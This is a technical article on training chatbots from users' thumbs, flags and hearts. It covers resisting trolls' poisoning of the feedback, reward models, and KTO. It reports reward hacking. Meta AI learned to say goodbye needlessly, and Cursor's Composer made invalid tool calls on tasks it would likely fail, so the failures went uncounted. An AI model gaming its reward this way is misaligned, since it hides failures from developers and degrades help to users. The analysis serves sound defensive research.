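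Ilagan's method also needs more data than most users provide. It requires at least twice as many messages as users, and each user must have used both labels, so someone who leaves only thumbs-downs would have to be removed before fitting the model. Adding more users without adding raters per message made the results worse.

### Which side is lying

The equations for agreement have a second solution. Users who are right 10, 10 and 40 percent of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as users who are right 90, 90 and 60 percent of the time. Latent class analysis has the same problem, since it can separate replies into two clusters but doesn't show which cluster is the good one. Switching which cluster is considered good also switches which group of users is considered honest and which is considered to be lying.

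Ilagan resolves this by assuming that the larger cluster is good, since any decent chatbot should produce acceptable replies more than half the time. The assumption is reasonable for a random sample of replies but isn't safe for flagged ones, about 51 percent of which were bad in the BlenderBot 3 data. A developer who sends only flagged replies to extra raters could therefore mistake the trolls for the helpers. Mixing in plenty of unflagged replies avoids this.

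Newer methods require the same choice. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how reliable each comparison between two replies is while training the model. Their objective has the same value if every label and every judgement of reliability is reversed. They choose between these two interpretations by starting from a model trained on the labels as given, which amounts to assuming that most labels are right.

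Trusted labels are a more reliable way to choose between solutions, and a few can be enough. If two solutions give opposite labels to every reply, and vetted annotators are right 90 percent of the time, the majority of five trusted labels will pick the right solution about 99 percent of the time. A larger set can also supply the starting estimates for EM. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels this way when combining the judgements of two language models.

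*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) showed that a similar result holds far beyond simple ratings. It assumed that only a fraction α of the data is genuine and that an attacker may choose the rest. If α is less than one half, the attacker can make fake data that look as plausible as the real data, so no algorithm can be sure of the right answer. But an algorithm can often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right. This works because fake data that resemble the genuine data can't change the answer much, and fake data that favor a very different answer form a separate group.

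The developer can then use a small verified dataset to pick the right answer from the list. Choosing among *m* candidates requires a number of verified examples roughly proportional to log *m*, so a list ten times as long needs only a few more examples. The proofs cover a broad class of statistical problems with well-behaved genuine data, but not fine-tuning a large language model.

The verified examples also have to cover whatever the attacker is targeting. Suppose two candidate solutions agree on everything except one politician, who comes up in one reply out of 10,000. A random set of 400 verified examples has only a 4 percent chance of including such a reply, so the developer would have to choose some of the examples by subject.

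### Getting more than one opinion on a private reply

The methods based on agreement need several people to rate the same reply, but on a chatbot usually only the person who asked the question sees the answer. Having one rating per reply seriously limits how well reversed labels can be detected. Luo and colleagues considered someone who knows people's true preferences and has to decide, for each comparison, whether its label has been reversed. If reversed and correct labels are equally common, and people prefer the better reply 90 percent of the time, that person will still be wrong 10 percent of the time. If people prefer it only 60 percent of the time, the error rate rises to 40 percent. Collecting more ratings of other replies won't help, because the missing information is about the comparison being judged.

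One solution is to show more people a random sample of the flagged replies, with extra replies from subjects where flags have suddenly increased. This would take far fewer ratings than checking every flag. Getting four extra ratings for each of BlenderBot 3's 55,798 flagged replies would take about 223,000 ratings, twice as many as its users gave in total.

Ilagan points out that users may object to strangers checking their conversations. The developer would need the users' consent and would have to remove identifying details first, as Meta did. Replies that make no sense without the personal details should go to vetted annotators or be left out.

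Who rates which reply also matters. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used a dataset in which 104 people had judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot responses. They simulated a developer who asks each person to judge only three responses and gets three judgements on each response. In one test, they used people's past judgements to send responses to those most likely to call them unsafe. A model trained on the resulting judgements flagged 72 percent of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16 percent when the assignments ignored past judgements, even though every judgement was sincere.

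That was the largest effect. A different division of the same data gave figures of 5 percent and zero. Still, a developer could cause such a shift by accident, for instance by sending each reply to the users who have agreed most with the company. Choosing second raters at random avoids this.

#### Hidden test items

A developer can also measure users' reliability directly by asking them to rate replies whose quality is already known. The chatbot could include these when it invites people to rate sample replies, but it shouldn't use them to answer real questions, because someone asking about a medicine shouldn't get a deliberately bad reply.

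Ten tests are enough for a rough judgement. If the pass mark is eight, a user who is right 90 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of passing, and someone who clicks at random has a 5 percent chance.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend test items that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. In their experiments, these items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to choose a particular option. However, questions with clear answers are usually easy, so passing shows that someone is paying attention but is little evidence that they can be trusted on tax law. The test can also miss a troll who cares only about one politician, because they have no reason to give wrong answers about recipes.

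#### Pooling similar cases

On popular subjects, the developer may be able to treat many private replies as one. If 300 people ask whether vaccines cause autism and the chatbot gives each much the same answer, their feedback is nearly equivalent to 300 ratings of a single reply. The developer can then apply the weighted vote and the EM method to the group.

Pooling replies that only look alike can make reliable users seem to disagree. Two answers about a drug may differ in a single digit of the dose. If they were pooled, users who flagged the wrong one would appear to disagree with those who liked the right one, and EM would lower the weight of whichever group was smaller. Pooling suits questions of tone, refusals and widely known facts better than calculations, code or dosages.

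#### Comparing each person with a trusted set

If users' ratings can't be compared with each other, the developer can compare each user's ratings with trusted data. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) searched for the predictor whose performance differed most between a source's data and a small trusted reference set. The larger the difference, the less weight that source got. A second term in the calculation kept the weight from going to only a few sources. In their experiments, this method did better than both training on all the data and training on the reference set alone.

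The method needs a fair amount of data from each source, so it would suit groups of accounts, such as everyone who signed up in the same week, better than a single user who has given only three ratings. Like cross-validation, it can also penalise people for being unusual, for instance if they ask only about a subject that the reference set barely covers.

### How much weighting helps

The most direct recent test comes from Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. They estimated the quality of items and the reliability of the people comparing them at the same time, using the model

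P(person *s* prefers *w* to *l*) = σ(βₛ × (r_w − r_l))

Here *r* is an item's quality and *σ* (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reliability *β* (beta) is 1 for a good judge, 0 for someone who answers at random and −1 for an adversary.

On a dataset of 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, the method ordered 79.21 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01 percent for a standard method that treats everyone alike. The difference is small probably because the dataset's creators had already used test items to remove spammers. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers and adversaries until these made up 44.4 percent of the workers. The standard method became much less accurate, while the methods that estimated reliability lost little accuracy.

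Weighting therefore mainly protects against trolls, but it can backfire when there are none. When Shejole and colleagues simulated data without adversaries and with few comparisons per person, estimating reliability made the results slightly worse because the estimates were noisy. The workers in the faces dataset made about 61 comparisons each, whereas BlenderBot 3 conversations with any marks had about two. It is sensible to keep most chatbot users' weights close to the average and make larger adjustments only for people who have left dozens of marks.

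*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to language models. Its method alternates between estimating annotators' reliability and inferring the true preferences, then uses the results to weight each preference in training. All these methods assume there is one true preference, but the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that annotators may differ in their values as well as in reliability.

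### Correcting for known error rates

Sometimes a developer knows how often users are wrong but not which ones are. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* how to train a classifier on such data by changing its *loss*, the penalty for a wrong prediction.

Let L_bad be the loss if the reply is really bad, and L_good the loss if it is really good. Ordinary training uses L_bad for every flagged reply and L_good for every liked one. The corrected versions are:

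flagged reply: [(1 − a) × L_bad − b × L_good] / (1 − a − b)

liked reply: [(1 − b) × L_good − a × L_bad] / (1 − a − b)

When a reply is actually bad, users flag it with probability 1 − *b* and like it with probability *b*. Averaging the two lines with those weights cancels the L_good terms and leaves exactly L_bad. The correction is therefore right on average, even though many individual labels are wrong.

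The BlenderBot 3 data give rough values for *a* and *b*. Among the replies that users rated, they flagged about 37 percent of those that crowdworkers called good and liked about 16 percent of those that crowdworkers called bad. With these values, the loss for a flag becomes 1.34 × L_bad − 0.34 × L_good, and the loss for a like becomes 1.79 × L_good − 0.79 × L_bad.

Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method that only changes how much each kind of label counts. With these error rates, a flag should count about 65 percent as much as a like. On artificial data, their methods were more than 88 percent accurate even when 40 percent of the labels were wrong.

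The method requires a + b to be less than 1. As the sum approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and small random variations in the data change the result enormously. The errors must also be random among good replies and among bad ones. If trolls flag 90 percent of the good answers about one politician, an average of 37 percent is far too low for that subject, and the attack still works. The correction suits ordinary carelessness, but a developer still needs the other defences against trolls.

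### Limits on any one person's influence

However good the estimates are, a single user shouldn't be able to decide what the chatbot says about a subject. Suppose 500 helpers have rated similar answers on a popular subject, each contributing a total weight of 2, or 1,000 altogether. Without a cap, one troll whose marks have a weight of 2 could outvote them all with 501 marks. If each user's total is capped at *c*, an attacker with *k* accounts can contribute at most k × c, which gives these figures:

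| Cap per user | Accounts needed against 500 helpers | Accounts needed against 20 helpers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 101 | 5 |
| 2 | 501 | 21 |

Selvam and colleagues estimated that a verified account costs $3 a month, so the 21 accounts would cost $63. A cap makes an attack on a popular subject much more expensive but offers little protection on an obscure one, where the developer needs trusted labels. The cap should apply to each subject separately, since an attacker could otherwise use an account's whole allowance on one target. A low cap also limits experts, because a pharmacist who correctly flags 50 wrong doses would count no more than someone who flags one.

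#### Raters who exaggerate

Users who aren't trolls may still exaggerate their feedback to make the chatbot share their taste. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one person who disagrees with everyone else changes the model's other choices by overstating a preference about something that nobody cares about.

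Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, any method under which nobody gains by misreporting can end up delivering only 1/*k* of the best achievable benefit, where *k* is the number of raters. The proof builds on the classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate either lets one voter decide everything or only ever considers two options. Both can turn out very badly for the group. The 1/*k* figure is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that a method for 1,000 users would usually deliver only a thousandth of the best achievable benefit.

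One compromise is to estimate each person's preferences separately and take the median. Suppose five people rate how formal a chatbot should be, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the last person says 60 instead, the average jumps from 4 to 14.8, but the median stays at 4. With enough data from each person, and some restrictions on the problem, people gain little by lying under this method. But chatbot users rarely give enough thumbs ratings to estimate each person's preferences separately, and an attacker with more than half the accounts still controls the median.

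Users can't exaggerate how strongly they feel with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because the rating has no degrees. A strategic user can only vote more often, which a cap on each user's total votes prevents.

### Trolls with a good record

A patient attacker can exploit reliability weights much as they can exploit user-level filters. Suppose an account leaves 50 honest marks and the developer finds them all correct. With one imaginary mark added to each of the correct and incorrect counts, its weight is log(51/1) = 3.93. If the account then leaves five false flags and the developer recognises all five as false, its weight falls to log(51/6) = 2.14, which is still more than the combined weight of five honest users who are each right 60 percent of the time.

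*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008) describes the *Influence Limiter*, a system for product recommendations that lets informative raters gain influence over time. It puts a fixed limit on the net damage an attacker can do, whatever the sequence of ratings. An attacker can do more harm than the limit only after doing enough good to offset the excess.

This works well if all errors are about equally serious. But a troll could gain influence by correctly rating 100 recipes, then use it to promote one false claim about an election. The system might count no net damage, even though the developer would consider the false claim more harmful than the recipe ratings were helpful. Users should therefore earn influence separately for each subject, so that an account with an excellent record on recipes starts with little weight on elections. Honest newcomers to a subject will also start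 with little weight.

Attackers who work together can defeat any method that looks only at ratings. Jagabathula and colleagues give the example of one honest worker and one adversary who always gives the opposite label. Without outside information, nobody can tell which is which. They proved that *k* colluding adversaries who know the honest workers' labels can likewise make themselves indistinguishable from a group of up to *k* honest workers. If only five honest users rate 40 replies on an obscure subject, five colluding trolls can make any ratings-only method misjudge at least 20 of them in the worst case.

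A developer can still have annotators check a random 5 percent of the flags about to enter training. If a campaign submits 20 false flags, there is a 64 percent chance that the annotators will check at least one, whether the flags come from one account or 20. But if they come from 20 accounts with good records, the annotators will probably treat the one they find as an honest mistake, unless they also check other recent flags on the same subject.

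## Choosing where flags enter training

After filtering and weighting the flags, a developer still has to decide how to use those that are left. The developer can train the chatbot on them directly, train a reward model on them and use it to label every reply, send the flagged replies to trusted annotators, or use the flags only to test new versions of the chatbot.

| Use of flags | Effect of having few flags | Effect of mistaken flags | What trolls can do |
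|---|---|---|---|
| Train on them directly | The chatbot learns only from rated replies | Each false flag counts against a good reply | Push down the replies they flag |
| Train a reward model | Every reply gets a label | Scattered errors partly cancel, but shared errors spread | Change the labels of similar replies that nobody rated |
| Send them to annotators | Annotators' time is the limit | Annotators reject the false flags they recognise | Choose what annotators look at, and waste their time |
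| Use them only for testing | A few thousand flags can make a useful test | False flags make the test less accurate | Make a good model look bad |

Suppose a chatbot has given 5,000 people the same accurate answer about a vaccine, and 100 of them rated it. If 90 helpers liked the answer and 10 trolls flagged it, training directly on the ratings includes ten updates against an accurate answer. A reward model trained on those ratings would probably label all 5,000 answers good, which makes the ten false flags harmless. But if there are 60 false flags and only 40 likes, the reward model may label all 5,000 answers bad, and the trolls' 60 flags then produce 5,000 mislabeled training examples.

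If annotators check the flags first, the same attack costs the developer 60 wasted checks.

### How much users' marks add to a reward model

Even after filtering out unreliable users, Xu and colleagues got only 82.0 percent accuracy from a reward model trained on users' marks, compared with 88.8 percent from one trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels. Training on both raised accuracy to 89.2 percent, or about seven more messages classified correctly in their small test set than with crowdworker labels alone.

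They also varied the number of crowdworker labels. These figures come from a separate validation set, and the users' marks are unfiltered.

| Crowdworker labels | Accuracy without users' marks | Accuracy with about 80,000 users' marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80.7% |
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% |

Fewer than 2,000 crowdworker labels were more useful than 80,000 thumbs ratings from users. Each label was usually the majority verdict of three people, so the smallest set of labels took about 5,800 judgements, which would cost less than $3,000 even at 50 cents each. Adding the users' ratings helped by about a point when labels were scarce and made almost no difference once there were 7,724 labels.

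The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users. Crowdworkers labeled the test set, so a model trained on other crowdworkers' labels had already learned their standards, while a model trained on thumbs lost points wherever users' tastes differed. About 30 percent of the crowdworkers' labels were for messages that users wrote, whereas users rated only the bot's replies. If the test set had the same mix, the model trained on thumbs was tested on user messages without having been trained on ratings of them.

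### Training BlenderBot 3x in different ways

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better chatbot, so Xu and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 on the deployment data in several ways. They used a method called the Cringe loss to make disliked replies less likely and trained the model to imitate the other replies.

They measured the share of new replies that the reward model rated as good. They also used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how much a reply's words overlap with those of a reply written by an expert at Meta.

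| Data added to training | Reward-model score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All of the bot's replies, good and bad | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Users' thumbs, used directly | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Labels from the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round on new replies | 94.5% | 17.76 |

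The full reward model had learned from users' thumbs, crowdworkers' labels and public safety datasets.

Using the thumbs directly raised the first score slightly but lowered the second below the baseline. Training a reward model on the same thumbs and having it label all the replies did better on both scores, even though it added no human judgements.

The first score is weak evidence because it comes from the same reward model that supplied the training labels in the last two rows. If that model rates long replies too highly, training on its labels will make the chatbot's replies longer and raise the score. Word overlap doesn't have this problem, but it is crude. If the expert recommends *Jaws* to someone who wants a film about the sea and the chatbot recommends *Titanic*, both replies are fine, but they share few words. Still, the full reward model did best on both scores, which is better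 evidence than either score alone.

There are two possible reasons why the reward model helped. It labelled the more than 95 percent of replies that users hadn't rated, and it may have corrected some of the users' mistakes. Xu and colleagues mention both but didn't separate their effects. An experiment could do so by having the reward model relabel only the replies that users had rated. If that did nearly as well as labelling everything, correcting mistakes would be the main benefit.

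Better scores didn't make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2 percent of the baseline's replies were safe, compared with 59.8 percent after training on the full reward model's labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that the labels reflected many things besides safety, and that some replies labeled good were still unsafe. They raised the share of safe replies above 99 percent by adding templated replies that change the subject, along with examples of when not to use them.

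The final 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x went through three rounds of labelling and training. Crowdworkers judged 85.3 percent of the original model's replies good, and this rose to 88.7, 90.9 and 94.4 percent after the first, second and third rounds. This is the strongest result in the study because people did the judging, but the test covered only 213 conversations, all chosen to be safe.

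Meta's result also doesn't show that the thumbs caused the improvement, because Meta didn't train a version without them. It used the full reward model, a separate safety classifier and, from the second round, hand-written rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. Since the thumbs added almost nothing to the reward model once it had enough crowdworker labels, most of the benefit probably came from those labels and the real conversations the crowdworkers labeled.

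### Using flags to find cases for annotators

If paid labels are so much better, developers could use flags to choose which replies to pay annotators to label. Flagged BlenderBot 3 replies were bad about three times as often as its replies in general, so annotators who checked flagged replies would find about three times as many faults for the same number of checks.

Flags help even more with rare faults. Only about 1.1 percent of the bot's replies were inappropriate, so someone would have to check about 91,000 random replies to find 1,000 inappropriate ones. Meta's crowdworkers checked all 2,272 replies that users had marked as inappropriate and found that about 1,230 were bad in some way.

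Labels from real conversations can greatly improve a safety classifier. Meta retrained BlenderBot 3's classifier with crowdworkers' labels on the deployment data. Its score for detecting unsafe messages in that data, which counts both missed messages and false alarms, rose from 51.4 to 98.4 out of 100. The old classifier had already screened the bot's replies during the deployment, so the unsafe replies left in the data were ones it had missed, which lowered its score. The flags also don't account for all of the improvement, since most of the labelled messages had not been flagged.

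Annotators should also see the user's comment, if there is one. Without it, a hurried annotator could overlook the fault, as language models sometimes did when Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested them.

Trolls can't choose the label under this system, but they can crowd out honest flags. If annotators check 1,000 flags a week and trolls send 9,000 false ones alongside 1,000 honest ones, a random sample will include only about 100 honest flags. Limiting how many checks each account and each subject can use reduces the damage. Annotators should also check some unflagged replies, because BlenderBot 3's users failed to flag about 94 percent of its bad replies.

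A developer can also combine the approaches by using a few checked labels to correct a reward model that learns mostly from users. *CleanRM* (2026) does this for ratings of single replies, and it allows the error rate to vary from one reply to another. This suits thumbs ratings, since users are probably much more reliable when rating recipes than when rating refusals. Such error rates generally can't be worked out from the noisy ratings alone, so the method needs a small set of checked labels for calibration. But that set may contain no examples of the subject a troll has chosen.

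### Meta AI and the heart reaction

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account so far of training a commercial chatbot on users' reactions. It uses heart reactions from the Meta AI chatbot. Users leave a heart by holding down on a message and picking the emoji, and about one message in 1,000 gets one.

They also considered thumbs, and looked at which signal best predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages that got a heart went with 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same increase went with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-downs. They chose hearts because these had the strongest positive link with staying, were common enough to train on and had a clear meaning.

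The evidence for favoring hearts over thumbs is fairly thin, because the differences are small and only correlational. People who like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, even if the replies they gave hearts to aren't why they return. A thumbs-down also predicted leaving almost as strongly as a heart predicted staying, so it isn't obvious that thumbs-downs should be left out.

#### Building the reward model

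Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They counted every reply without one as a negative example. Most of these replies had received no reaction at all, so the model learned what people love but learned very little about what they dislike.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies to the same request, whereas a heart or a thumb rates only one reply. Han and colleagues tested whether single ratings are enough, using Anthropic's public dataset of paired replies. They randomly kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad depending on whether annotators had preferred it. A model trained on these labels was about 3 percent less accurate at picking the better reply than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. Because the labels came from annotators,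 the test shows that single ratings can work when the raters are reasonably honest.

The heart model often gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They dropped the filter, left adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals. They also found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

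#### What happened to the chatbot

To train the chatbot, Han and colleagues combined the heart model with a helpfulness model and a safety model, both trained on expert annotators' judgements. The chatbot generated four replies to each request and was trained towards the one with the highest reward, with a penalty to limit drift from the original model. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version, but set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They compared the three versions on real users.

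| Result | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase of 28 percent means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, but the helpfulness score fell by about 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero, so the difference between two scores is more informative. If the scores work as the training method assumes, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56 percent of the time. This loss is modest for any one reply but noticeable over millions of conversations.

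The "bye" figures are an example of *reward hacking*, where training raises a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every reply to a user typing gibberish, and one version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

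Filtering out trolls wouldn't have prevented this, because the hearts were presumably sincere. Many were for the conversation as a whole, but the reward model credited them to the last message.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a reply for hearts only if it also scores well on helpfulness. A needless goodbye would then earn no reward. Under the weighted sum they used, a large enough heart score could make up for a low helpfulness score.

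### What CharacterFlywheel kept

Another Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team based its main reward on annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies. It also trained models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, or leave a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a comment.

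It kept only the models for continuing and for thumbs-ups, and used them to help rank candidate replies rather than as rewards in reinforcement learning. The developers' models write several replies to a real user's message, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough.

Nie and colleagues found four problems with using these predictions as rewards:

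- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model learns to prefer long answers to useful questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments, so the model learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative marks varies greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict marks from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
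- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction too much, so a mediocre reply gets a high score if the user was already happy.

Most of these problems would affect thumbs-downs too. If people mostly flag a reply after five failed attempts to get what they want, a reward model may learn to penalise whatever the chatbot says to a frustrated person. A developer can check for this by using the reward model to score the same reply after a friendly conversation and after an angry one. If the scores differ a lot, they depend partly on how the user behaved.

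Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of version 12. Their reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on real users' messages, but only 43.7 percent on internal test conversations. When they released it, a measure of how much people used the characters fell 2.9 percent. They now aim to keep the reward model's win rate on real users' messages below 65 percent. This was a case of training too hard against a reward model. Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, so the failure doesn't show that users' signals were at fault.

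The reason for keeping thumbs-ups and continued conversations is that, in a small study, both agreed closely with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences. That agreement makes them look reliable, but it also means they add less new information. A signal that disagreed with annotators might have been noise, or it might have shown something they had missed.

Ranking candidates is less risky than reinforcement learning because it can only select from replies that existing models already write, but it doesn't remove the risk. Han and colleagues' method also picked the best of several replies, but repeated this for about 10,000 steps, and the chatbot still learned to say "bye".

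### Learning from what users do next

Users click thumbs buttons so rarely that some developers use other user behaviour as feedback instead. The coding company Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training Tab on whether people accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the developers get far more feedback than a thumbs button could supply.

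Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards, trains a new version, tests it and can release it about every five hours. In an experiment with real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

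Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

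A chatbot developer could create the same loophole by excluding all flags on refusals from training. If refusing a hard question never counts against the model but a wrong answer does, training will favour refusals. Having annotators check flagged refusals prevents this only if training still penalises the needless refusals.

Cursor's five-hour training cycle would be riskier for a public chatbot. Programmers who reject good code make their own work harder, which discourages trolling, but a chatbot user loses nothing by falsely flagging an answer. The short cycle also leaves little time to notice that 50 accounts have started flagging the same answer.

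Another option is to learn from the user's next message. A model can often identify the problem with its reply when given the user's response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) therefore trains the model towards the reply it would have written given that response, without a reward model or ratings. Training on real conversations this way improved results on standard benchmarks. In the earlier *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using the content of users' complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

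Follow-up messages say much more than a thumb, but they also let trolls supply the words, which was the danger with Tay.

### Using flags only for testing

Developers can also learn from flags without training on them. OpenAI describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error in its system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often because it made more claims per answer. OpenAI notes that these conversations are especially prone to errors and don't represent ordinary use.

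A test like this can exaggerate progress if the developer compares new answers with the ones that users flagged. Suppose a model gets each question wrong one time in five, at random. The flagged answers are all wrong, so they score zero. If the same model answers those questions again, it will score about 80 percent without having improved. The old and new models should therefore both generate new answers for the comparison.

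Noisy marks can do more damage in a test than in training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare pairs of replies and trained reward models on their verdicts. A model trained on one annotator's verdict per pair matched 71.0 percent of the unanimous verdicts, and a model trained only on unanimous verdicts matched 70.9 percent, so the extra noise in training did no harm. Noise in the test, however, hid most of the improvement from training. Accuracy rose from 66.8 to 71.0 percent when tested against unanimous verdicts, but only from 59.0 to 60.2 percent when tested against single verdicts. The annotators were honest and were judging how engaging a reply was, so the result may not hold for trolls or for factual questions.

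A reward model trained on users' marks can also be used to test versions of a chatbot. Han and colleagues used one to score ten versions of Meta AI on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the change in hearts after each version reached users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. But those versions hadn't been trained to earn hearts. In two cases where the developers did train for hearts, the average score rose by 18 and 33 percent, while hearts from users rose by 9.7 and 28 percent. The developers also couldn't have predicted the goodbyes from a high score. A reward model is therefore a better test before a developer starts training on it.

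### When each use is defensible

Training directly on flags is reasonable when most flags in a random sample turn out to be right and trolls have little reason or opportunity to interfere. An internal company assistant might meet both conditions. BlenderBot 3 met neither, and training directly on its users' flags worked badly.

A reward model makes better use of sparse marks, but the developer needs trusted labels to check it on each subject before using it to label millions of replies. The marks should count for less than helpfulness and safety, and someone should read the new model's replies to look for habits like saying "bye". For subjects with few ratings, the developer should ignore the reward model's labels or have annotators confirm them.

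Sending flags to annotators is the best default for refusals, medicine, politics and other areas where a wrong label could do serious harm or an attacker has something to gain. It costs more per flag, but BlenderBot 3's results suggest that a few thousand checked labels can be more useful than tens of thousands of thumbs ratings. A small developer who can't afford a few thousand checked labels, or can't tell which flags came from the same user, should keep flags out of training and use them to decide what to test.

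Most developers will want to combine these methods. They should then keep the flags they test on separate from the ones they train on, preferably by setting aside whole users and testing on a later period. If the same troll's flags appear in both sets, a poisoned model will look like an improvement. Han and colleagues tested their heart model on conversations that took place after all of its training examples.

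## Training on single thumbs with KTO

A developer who trains a chatbot directly on thumbs, or on single good-or-bad labels from annotators or a reward model, needs a rule for turning each rating into an update. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed such a rule in *KTO*. It is called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and it learns from one rated reply at a time.

### Why DPO needs pairs

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a chatbot on pairs of replies to the same request, one of which somebody preferred. It uses the *implied reward* of each reply:

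r = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

If training makes the seafood reply a quarter as likely as it was, r is log(¼), or −1.39. If training doubles a reply's probability, r is 0.69. DPO's loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × (r of the preferred reply − r of the rejected reply))

where σ is the logistic function and β is a setting, often 0.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so DPO can't use a reply that a user rated on its own.

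A developer could supply the missing half of the pair, for example by having the chatbot write a second answer to the question about sea films and treating it as better than the flagged one, even though nobody has compared the two. When half the flags are false, many flagged replies will be at least as good as their replacements.

Real pairs can also cause problems for DPO. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025), it failed when the good and bad replies were almost identical, such as two commands that differed in one number.

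### How KTO scores a reply

KTO compares a reply's implied reward with a reference point, z₀, rather than with another reply's reward. In theory, z₀ is the average implied reward of all the replies the trained model might give. This average is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. The divergence starts at zero and can't be negative.

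Calculating z₀ exactly would require the model to write many new replies, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the current batch of training examples. They pair each request with the reply to a different request, so a question about films might be paired with a recipe. They then average the implied rewards of these mismatched replies, and use zero if the average is negative. If four mismatched replies have rewards of 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, z₀ is 0.2 for the whole batch. The matched replies would give a poor estimate because people often picked them as clear examples of good or bad replies.

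The estimate is biased, and small batches make it unreliable. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, recommends processing at least four examples at a time.

KTO then gives each rated reply a value:

liked reply: v = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

flagged reply: v = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

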